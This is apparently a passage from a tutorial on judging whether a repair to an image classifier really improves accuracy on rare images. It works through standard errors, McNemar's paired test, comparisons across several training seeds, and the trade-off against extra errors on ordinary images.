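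Now suppose that the test set contains 200 rare images, and the accuracy on them rises from 60 to 66 per cent after a repair. If the two results came from separate samples of images, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The standard error of the 6-point rise is 4.8 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15 points. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence of a real change. With separate samples, each would need about 520 images for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors.

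But both networks classified the same 200 images, and a paired test makes use of this. It ignores the images that both got right or both got wrong and looks only at those on which they differ. The number of correct answers rose from 120 to 132, which could have happened in very different ways:

| | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few answers changed | 14 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
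| Many answers changed | 50 | 38 | 4.7 | 0.24 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. In the first case, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. In the second, the retrained network gave different answers on 88 images, and the small surplus of improvements could easily be luck. The two accuracies alone don't distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to save the answer to every image.

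Even a p-value of 0.004 shows only that these two networks differ on images of this kind. Retraining on unchanged data with a new seed might produce a similar difference. The analyst can instead use several seeds to train networks on the repaired data and on the control data. For each image, the analyst subtracts the share of control networks that classified it correctly from the share of repaired-data networks that did. The average of these differences estimates the effect of the repair, and their spread across images gives its standard error for this set of trained networks. Comparing the averages for individual seeds shows whether the effect depends on one unusually good run.

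A repair that helps on rare images can still increase the total number of errors. Suppose the 200 rare images belong to a test set of 10,000, and the repaired network gets 12 more of them right but loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on the other 9,800. That is about 20 more errors on the ordinary images, and about 8 more overall. The gain on rare images might still be worth it for a system that detects pedestrians, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photographs. It's best to decide before seeing the results how large a loss is acceptable.
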